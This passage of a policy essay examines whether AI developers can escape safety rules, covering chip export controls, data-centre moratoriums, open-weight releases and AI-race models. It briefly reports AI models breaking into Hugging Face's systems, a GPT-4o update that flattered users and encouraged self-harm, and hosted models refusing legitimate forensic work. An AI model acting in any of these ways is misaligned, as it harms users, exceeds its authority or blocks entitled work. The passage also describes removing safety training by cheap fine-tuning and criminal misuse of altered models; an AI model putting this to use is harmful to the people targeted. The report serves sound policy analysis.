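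The US government responded by changing what the export rule applies to. Chinese companies expected the change, and The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), published on 12 November, describes them hurrying to reserve computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department's new rule took effect a week later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of such companies.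 If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier has to assume that the rule covers them.

A Chinese developer therefore no longer benefits from renting in Malaysia rather than Singapore, or from renting through a subsidiary. To escape the rule, it would have to move its parent company's headquarters out of China, and since Manus it can't expect Beijing to let its technology leave the country.

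The rule leaves developers some room. The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the 10,000 processors that Barnett gives as the lower figure for a frontier training run. But 750 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, could in five to six months do the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer might therefore train a useful model without anyone needing a licence, but could not train several at once or repeat many failed runs.

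The countries that host the data centres have mostly sided with Washington. The Standard's *Singapore in damage control after Nvidia scandal exposes China loophole* (2026) reports that Singapore said it doesn't condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia has told operators with the most advanced chips to follow the American rule. It also describes a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips that its maker shipped legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and that later turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Malaysia admits that it has no specific law against re-exporting chips, so it may be unable to do much even if it is willing to help.

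It is too early to say how well the new rule works. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the first deadline falls in February 2027. Offshore training went on for about a year and a half before the government that wanted to stop it changed the law, which is a long time for a developer that needs only one or two training runs to catch up.

### American data centres after the 2026 elections

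Restrictions on data centres in the United States may now push some of them abroad. In the elections of 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of towns backed limits on new data centres, mostly out of concern about electricity, water and land. Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* counts 41 local ballot measures, all but one of which passed, and cites a tally of 372 moratoriums and 43 permanent bans across the country. New York already had a statewide moratorium.

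Larger restrictions may follow. One tracking project recorded the positions of 34 winning candidates for governor, and twelve of them support data-centre bans or moratoriums, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity. Texas, Georgia and Ohio together account for more than 40% of planned capacity, and Texas elected a governor who wants a pause.

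The day after the vote, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data-centre plan in Malaysia. A project of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the result can't have caused it, though the months of growing opposition beforehand might have contributed. Anthropic had warned investors in October that moratoriums could delay or prevent construction of facilities it needs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* reports that the company was looking abroad to reduce its reliance on US sites.

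Most of the industry figures he quotes expect a partial shift, which one calls "diversification, not an exodus". Stanislav Kazanov of the software firm Innowise thinks developers will first go to friendlier American states, federal land, or sites with their own power supply. He expects data centres for training to leave the country more readily than those that answer American users' requests, which need to be close to the users.

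That difference makes it easier to avoid a law that requires a licence for large training runs within a country, because training is the easiest part of the computing to send abroad. If the law instead applied to any company with its headquarters in the country, wherever it trained, Google would still need the licence to train in Malaysia. Lawmakers can write the rule this way without another government's consent, although checking what happens in a foreign data centre may be harder.

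American companies would also stay within reach of federal law abroad. The November export rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, but exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States as long as the exporter reports them. A developer can avoid an Ohio town's zoning vote by building in Malaysia, but it still depends on the US government to allow the chip exports.

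The morning after the elections, Elon Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". A developer operating there would still have a regulator, because under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it.

### Threats to leave

Companies have threatened to leave over AI safety rules much more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then a draft, but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He was talking about withdrawing a product, since the company's headquarters and main laboratory were in San Francisco and it had little in Europe to relocate. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and later that year it announced an office in Dublin.

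California's SB 1047, debated in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so leaving the state wouldn't help unless they gave up Californian business too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco.

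A company can easily threaten to move, but the threat isn't always a bluff. Wiener's reply shows how to test it, by asking whether the move would take the company out of the law's reach.

Companies change their legal seat when the move is easy and achieves what they want. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* reports that Tesla and SpaceX moved theirs to Texas from Delaware, where many large American companies register, and that Dropbox chose Nevada. According to the article, leaving became easier once a simple majority of shareholders could approve it. Reincorporation changes which state's company law governs disputes between shareholders and directors. It doesn't exempt a chatbot from safety rules where people use it, so these moves are weak evidence of how AI developers would respond to a safety law.

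There is no public record of a frontier developer moving its seat, headquarters or training to avoid an AI safety rule. The closest cases are Alibaba and ByteDance, which were avoiding controls on the supply of chips. This is only weak evidence against the claim that developers "can generally relocate easily". Governments have so far imposed few safety rules that would heavily burden a frontier developer, so the saving from moving (*S*) has been small, and even a firm that could move easily would have had little reason to. A rule that delayed every new American model by six months would be a much better test, but no country has imposed one like it on frontier developers.

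### Would AI agents make developers more mobile?

Existing companies find it hard to move partly because of their people. Researchers have families, managers want to be near investors, and some staff would resign rather than emigrate. Inference Magazine argues that these ties will weaken as AI agents do a larger share of a company's work. A firm made up mostly of agents could choose its jurisdiction much more freely, because software can switch data centres more easily than a team of engineers can relocate.

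The article extends this to laboratory science. An AI system could use a headset to guide an untrained worker through an experiment, which would make on-site experts less important. The article notes, however, that the need for specialised equipment and practical know-how would keep much of this work where it is for some time. It predicts that once companies have more choice, they will look for plentiful computing power, cheap electricity and favourable regulation, all of which Europe may struggle to offer.

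The argument is plausible for labour. If agents replaced 900 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers, the developer would have to persuade only 100 people to emigrate, and *C* would fall. But the agents would need far more chips and electricity than the researchers did. The developer could shift their work from Ohio to Malaysia overnight only if it already had capacity there, and under the November rule a supplier would need an American licence to provide a large amount of that capacity to a Chinese company. Replacing staff with agents also would not reduce *L*, because a developer with no human employees would still lose its German customers if it refused to follow German rules on sales.

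## What can a country do about models whose weights are released abroad?

A company that relocates still has an address, staff and bank accounts, so a government can pursue it. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, people all over the world end up with copies, and nobody has a list of who has them.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can withdraw a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an older version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If evaluators found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected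 version but couldn't take back the copies people already had.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model privately can leave them off. Others are trained into the model itself, and a user can undo those by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on chosen examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to break a closed model's safety training with ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20. Closed models therefore share the weakness, but OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers upload, close an account or shut down the service. A developer can't do any of this for a model whose weights it has given away.

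Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that one person who removes a model's safeguards can pass the altered model on to thousands of others. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and at Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own models. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

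Nobody can centrally monitor how private copies of a model are used. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic noticed in September 2025 that a state-sponsored group was using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic could notice this because it ran the agent as its own service. If the group had used a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI company would have had a record of the requests.

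The size of the best models gives some protection against misuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This excludes most people with only a gaming computer, but not a foreign intelligence service or a successful ransomware gang. The protection also fades as smaller models reach the same capability.

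### One release is enough

To keep a dangerous model out of circulation, a government needs every developer that could build it to hold it back. Suppose *n* developers reach the same capability and each has a probability *p* of publishing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of publishing its model's weights, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. With twenty developers, each one's chance would have to be about 0.5% to bring the total down to 10%. A country that hosts five of the twenty and stops all five from publishing reduces the chance of a release only from 88% to 79%.

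Independence means that one developer's decision gives no information about what the others will do. Real developers share governments, investors and news, so they may well make the same choice. For example, there might be an even chance that a government stops all twenty from publishing, and a 20% chance that each developer publishes if it doesn't. Each developer would still have a 10% chance of publishing overall, but the chance of at least one release would now be 49%. Competition can have the opposite effect, because a company short of customers has more to gain from publishing when its rivals keep their models closed.

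The calculation also covers only whether a release happens, but the timing matters too. Delaying the first release by a year gives defenders another year, even if a release was always going to happen.

Nearly all the companies behind the leading open-weight models are in China or the United States, so either government could change many of these probabilities at once.

### China's controls on its own developers

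China has begun to use that power by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The controls would restrict the transfer abroad of core technology, including weights, for some models trained on "important data", which roughly means data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. They would apply to models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best on measures such as performance and usage. The government also proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

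Companies have had to register such exports in advance since the day of the announcement, before the rules were final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

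So far the regime looks lenient towards open release. The draft excludes open-source technology that is already public, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after registration had begun. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and noted that Xi Jinping had called for both in the same speech.

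Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models before release. The proposed ban is one likely reason, though Alibaba could also have decided that publishing weights was losing it too much revenue.

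How a developer removes an ability from a model affects how easily others can restore it. Casper and colleagues report promising results from filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, since a model that never learned something is harder to retrain than one that only refuses. But one attempt to do this with gpt-oss failed. Hacking is harder to filter out because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

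Other countries benefit from these controls but have no say in them. China's stated aims include some that most governments share, such as protecting critical infrastructure and keeping AI under human control. But a European regulator worried about fake photographs or consumer fraud can't assume that a Chinese licensing official will refuse an export on those grounds.

### What a country can control after a release

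A country where the developer has no presence can still regulate the companies and equipment that people use to obtain and run a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can likewise still work after a model's weights are published, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

| Point of control | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
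|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms | People who download from well-known sites | People who already have a copy or use a foreign site |
| Cloud providers | Customers who rent chips or pay to use a hosted model | Owners of suitable hardware, customers of foreign clouds |
| Commercial deployers | Businesses that use a model in products or internal systems | Criminals, hobbyists, firms that conceal the model's origin |
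| Public procurement | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else |
| Hardware | Developers training new models, operators of large clusters | People running finished models on chips they already own |

Removing a model from a hosting platform works best if the government acts before the model becomes popular and if there are few other places to get it. Chinese developers often publish in several places. Tencent's image generator HunyuanImage 3.0, for example, is on Hugging Face and on two Chinese sites, ModelScope and GitCode. An American order to Hugging Face wouldn't affect the other two, although a German company might hesitate to use a model that Hugging Face had removed.

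Cloud providers cover a larger share of ordinary use, because few people own 18 data-centre chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often the best point of control. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks similarly argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, regardless of who made the model. If an American company runs Kimi K3 on American servers, a US law could require it to check who its customers are, filter their requests and report attacks, much as the provider of a closed model does.

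This could cover a lot of activity. According to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, Chinese models handled close to 60% of the text processed in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many AI models. The figure probably overstates the Chinese share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a choice of models.

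Businesses that build a model into their products are also easy to find. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb's customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen and that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi. Airbnb would obey a ban, unlike the hackers who, according to the security company CrowdStrike, used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

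Procurement rules need no new powers over private companies, because a government can refuse to buy a product, but it has to know which AI models the product uses. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

Chip controls mostly affect models that have not yet been trained. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that the November export rule has put pressure on Chinese developers training new models, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen on its own chips. The rule does not affect copies of the current Qwen. It starts at about 750 H100s, roughly forty times the number needed to hold Kimi K3 in memory.

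A country can also limit the damage from copies it can't control. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. A hospital that fixes these is safer from attacks using any model, including models unknown to regulators. Better security helps less with other harms, and it doesn't protect people from having their faces used in fake photographs.

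### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act can cover a foreign open-weight model. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, reads the Act as applying whenever someone makes a model available in the EU, for example by putting it on Hugging Face. But a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation that developers of closed models must give regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

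The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, and keep it secure, even if the weights are public.

The limit leaves out some strong models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute that triggers the presumption, and better algorithms will let more capable models stay under the limit too.

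De Gregorio sees another problem in how "open-source" is defined. Under the strictest definition, a developer has to publish its training data as well as its weights, which hardly any do. Most open-weight models would then lose the exemption, and their developers might stop releasing them in Europe. Under a looser definition, risky models could escape scrutiny.

He also doubts that rules written for closed models make sense for open ones. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once the developer has published them, and usage limits and monitoring don't work on a private copy. The Act's most useful requirement for developers of open models is therefore evaluation before release, while they can still decide not to publish.

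Gomes points to a gap in the Commission's guidelines, under which someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing a model's safeguards is the most dangerous change a person can make, but it takes so little computing power that it may not count as significant.

### Tencent's licence for everywhere except the EU, Britain and South Korea

A developer can also try to use its licence to keep a model out of strictly regulated markets. Tencent (2025) released HunyuanImage 3.0 under a licence that covers the whole world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Nobody may use, copy or distribute the model or its outputs in those places, and licensees elsewhere may not pass it on to people there. Any dispute must go to a court in Hong Kong.

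The clause probably deters respectable companies. A Munich design agency that used the model would have no licence and no support from Tencent, and its larger clients might refuse the work. The clause also helps Tencent argue that it never offered the model in Europe. That argument may fail if De Gregorio is right that publishing a model on Hugging Face is enough to bring it under the Act.

The clause does very little against anyone else. It is a legal condition, and the file runs just as well in Munich as in Singapore. To enforce it, Tencent would have to identify a private user in Europe and sue in Hong Kong, and it has no obvious reason to spend money doing so. Someone in a permitted country can also lawfully use the model to make an image that then spreads widely in Europe, even though the licence bans displaying it there.

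Market rules have little force against a company that gives its weights away, because it has few paying customers and can leave the European market with almost no loss of revenue. If it leaves, the regulator loses its leverage over the company, but the model remains easy to get. Developers that also sell a hosted version in Europe still have revenue at stake.

### The American debate of July 2026

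The United States came closest to restricting foreign open-weight models after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Officials had considered it before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the administration had weighed four ideas in 2025:

- adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to them without a licence
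- publishing an official warning about them
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using powers over supply chains against Chinese open models

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all four.

Kimi K3 revived the idea because it was cheap and scored close to the best American models on well-known tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", as Lawfare reported. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models.

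American companies that use or profit from open models objected within days. In a letter of 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a broader letter. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that the signatories warned that sweeping controls could leave businesses more dependent on closed models. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, OpenAI later signed a letter against regulating open weights, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese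 models. The article adds that cheap Chinese models put pressure on the two companies' prices.

The Atlantic Council article also raises the practical question of how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or a model that an American start-up improved and someone later hosted in Europe. A list of forbidden developers would not be enough to settle those cases.

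Several commentators have proposed conditions instead of a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would require every model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons as a condition of market access. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but argues that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. The United States could impose either policy without a treaty. Both would work much better on cloud providers and businesses than on people with private copies.

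By mid-October the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a turn to procurement bans and technical defences against distillation. In November officials were considering a rule that would only require companies such as Airbnb to disclose their use of Chinese models. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that the rule would discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

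The United States had the legal tools to do more, but many American companies didn't want it to. The debate is therefore better evidence about political will than about what a country can enforce. It was also largely about copying, commercial competition and dependence on China. The companies that wrote the July letters would have found it harder to object if an open-weight model had helped someone carry out a major attack.

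### The case against restricting open weights

Gomes argues that restrictions can leave a government knowing less than before, because if it bans a model and offers nothing comparable, some people will run the model on private machines, rent foreign servers or buy smuggled chips. He cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. He also points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

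The survey shows that people ignore their employers, which is weaker evidence that they would ignore a law with penalties. A ban can also push activity out of a government's sight only if the government could see it before. A bank that runs Qwen through Amazon's cloud is visible and would probably obey a ban, and a hacker with a private copy was already invisible. Gomes' argument best fits the people in between, such as small firms and researchers who need a cheap model and might move to an offshore service.

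He also objects that restrictions make countries depend on foreign services. Only 30 countries have public cloud sites with the chips that AI needs, and the United States and China have 49 of the 101 sites. Most governments can't afford to train a frontier model, but they can download an open one, adapt it to local languages and keep sensitive data in the country.

A government can quickly cut off a hosted model, unlike one that users have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls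 to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented and notes that a customer with staff in Canada has gone to court to overturn it.

Defenders also use open models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model for its forensic analysis because hosted models had blocked the work. Tse and colleagues add that outside researchers can inspect open weights for flaws and check a developer's claims, and that some safety research is impossible without them.

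The dependence argument is much stronger against stopping releases at the source than against limiting use in one country. Kenya could still download Kimi if the United States banned it, but if China stopped Moonshot from publishing weights, Kenya would have only ageing copies and whatever American companies chose to release. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to use open-weight models as one hedge among several, and warn that this hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume.

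Gomes wants to leave weights open and move the controls into hardware. Chips could record what they run, give inspectors proof of compliance, and limit large jobs that lack such proof. He thinks this would probably need an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He acknowledges that older chips lack these features and that large-scale checks raise civil liberties problems. Until most of the older chips wear out, someone with a private copy of the weights could keep running the model on them.

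## Do AI developers cut safety because their rivals do?

The fourth step of the argument is that careless developers take business from careful ones, who then lower their own standards. Several formal models describe how this could happen, and one team has run such a race with volunteers. In all the models, competition can make developers less careful, but whether slow progress makes this more likely depends on the model.

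### Why a small lead means less safety

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its speed without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

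A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which gives the runner-up a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays only if

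*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. It chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the runner-up then closes half the gap, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, even though its own skills and preferences haven't changed.

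More teams make a close race more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). When enmity is 1, the winner's average safety is also 1/(*n* + 1). The table compares this case with two others in the model.

| Teams | Enmity 1, no team knows any capability | Enmity 1, teams know all capabilities | Enmity 0.5, teams know all capabilities |
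|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In the model, ten fully hostile teams (an enmity of 1) that know their own and one another's capabilities have a 91% chance of disaster. The risk is slightly lower if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because none can then tell that the race is close. If each team knows only its own capability, average safety at an enmity of 1 is the same as with full information. AI companies publish benchmark scores, so they are probably closer to having full information than to having none.

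The model seems to support the argument's link between slow progress and undercutting if the lead is measured in capability. Slower progress can shrink that lead, and a smaller lead means less safety. The link disappears if the lead is measured in time, because a developer that is four months ahead can spend almost four months on extra tests and still release first, however fast the frontier is moving. Slow progress would make that developer less careful only if it also shortened the four-month lead, or if the precautions reduced capability as well as taking time.

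The model also leaves out customers and governments. One team takes the whole prize, and nobody buys a product because it is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, which can't happen to a team in this model.

One remedy is to make winning less valuable. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every developer to give away a share τ of any enormous profit. The promise multiplies enmity by

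(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*),

where *d* is how much the developers dislike the causes that receive the money, on the same scale as enmity. If they pledge half the prize to causes with a *d* of 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31. The leader with a lead of 0.2 then raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64. To get developers to join, the paper suggests that the pledge should bind only once every competitor has signed. A single holdout could then cancel it for everyone.

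### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about slow progress, at least under some conditions. In its model, two developers race through *W* steps. They share a small benefit *b* at each step, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*. A safe developer bears a cost *c* at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

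In a short race the prize is worth so much more than the small benefits that only the prize matters. Two safe developers each earn *B*/2*W* per step on average. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and each earn *sB*/2*W*, which they keep with probability 1 − *p*. Both are therefore better off being safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That doesn't mean they will be. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and earns *sB*/*W* per step, again with probability 1 − *p*, while the safe one gets almost nothing. Safe behaviour tends to spread only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

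*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers are careful for their own sake when the risk of a setback is above 78%. When the risk is below 33%, they are better off if all of them take it. Between 33% and 78%, every developer would prefer that all of them be safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Adding competitors raises the 78% threshold, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners and wins.

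In a long race, the prize for finishing first adds little to what a developer earns at each step. The paper's model sets the prize at 10,000 and the benefit at 4 per step, so the prize is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million. A developer that cuts corners in the long race therefore gains little from finishing first, and a rival can respond by cutting corners too. When the risk of a setback is 60%, unsafe developers come to dominate the short race and safe ones the long race.

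In some long races where the risk is fairly low, developers can be more cautious than is good for their combined earnings, and closer monitoring makes this worse. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should sometimes be encouraged, but they measure welfare only by developers' earnings. A government that also cared about accident victims would accept more caution.

So slow progress could make developers safer, which is the opposite of what the argument requires. Whether it does depends on how developers make their money. If AI advances gradually and companies earn most of their income from steady sales, they are in one long race. But a developer might treat each new model as a separate contest for a year of market leadership, in which case twenty years of gradual progress would be twenty short races. Developers spend heavily on each new frontier model, which makes the second description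 at least plausible.

Safety also depends on which developers compete with each other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same race on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. When all developers had the same number of rivals, the results barely changed. When a few developers had many more rivals than the rest, unsafe behaviour fell in almost every setting. The paper suggests that governments could influence all developers by targeting this well-connected minority, which would favour national rules if the minority is based in one or two countries. However, the simulations used at least a hundred developers, and it is unclear how well they describe a frontier with perhaps ten.

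### What the models assume about regulators

None of these models includes the option of moving to another country. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator. In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe developer has some chance of being detected at each step, wherever it is based.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) add regulators to that model. They assume one government with enough power to make any company that wants to deploy advanced AI use a licensed private regulator, which is in effect a market rule without gaps. In their model, companies behave more safely when they can see that their regulator is good at detecting violations. They also warn against paying regulators only for the violations they catch, because a good regulator deters violations and would then earn less. The model has private regulators competing under one government, so it doesn't cover competition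 between governments.

As with meatpacking and steamboats, a single authority that could detect and punish unsafe work would be enough in most of these models.

A weak safety rule can make AI less safe, even without foreign competition. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two firms. An upstream developer builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree, and a downstream company adapts the model, adds more safety and sells the product. The two share the revenue, which grows with the product's safety.

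Suppose a developer and the downstream firm that sells the finished product each receive revenue equal to the product's final safety level, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Each firm earns the most by adding 0.5, so the product's safety is 1. Then a regulator requires only the downstream firm to sell products with safety of at least 0.9. The developer can add no safety, because the downstream firm must then supply the full 0.9 itself. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the downstream firm still makes a small profit, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9. If the regulator also requires the developer to add at least 0.5, the product's safety returns to 1.

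This is a model of a supply chain, so it doesn't show that a strict country loses safety when its neighbour is lax. Its result may still matter to a country that can regulate the businesses that use a foreign AI model but not the model's developer. The effect also depends on the developer earning money from the finished product. A company that gives its weights away and gets nothing from the businesses that use them never had that reason to invest in safety.

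### A race with real people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 finished. Each volunteer played a technology company competing against one other company, and in every round both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Players also earned points immediately from their choices.

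| Participant's choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gave it an expected length of nine rounds. The company that had gone further won 100 points, and tied companies shared them. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had been unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

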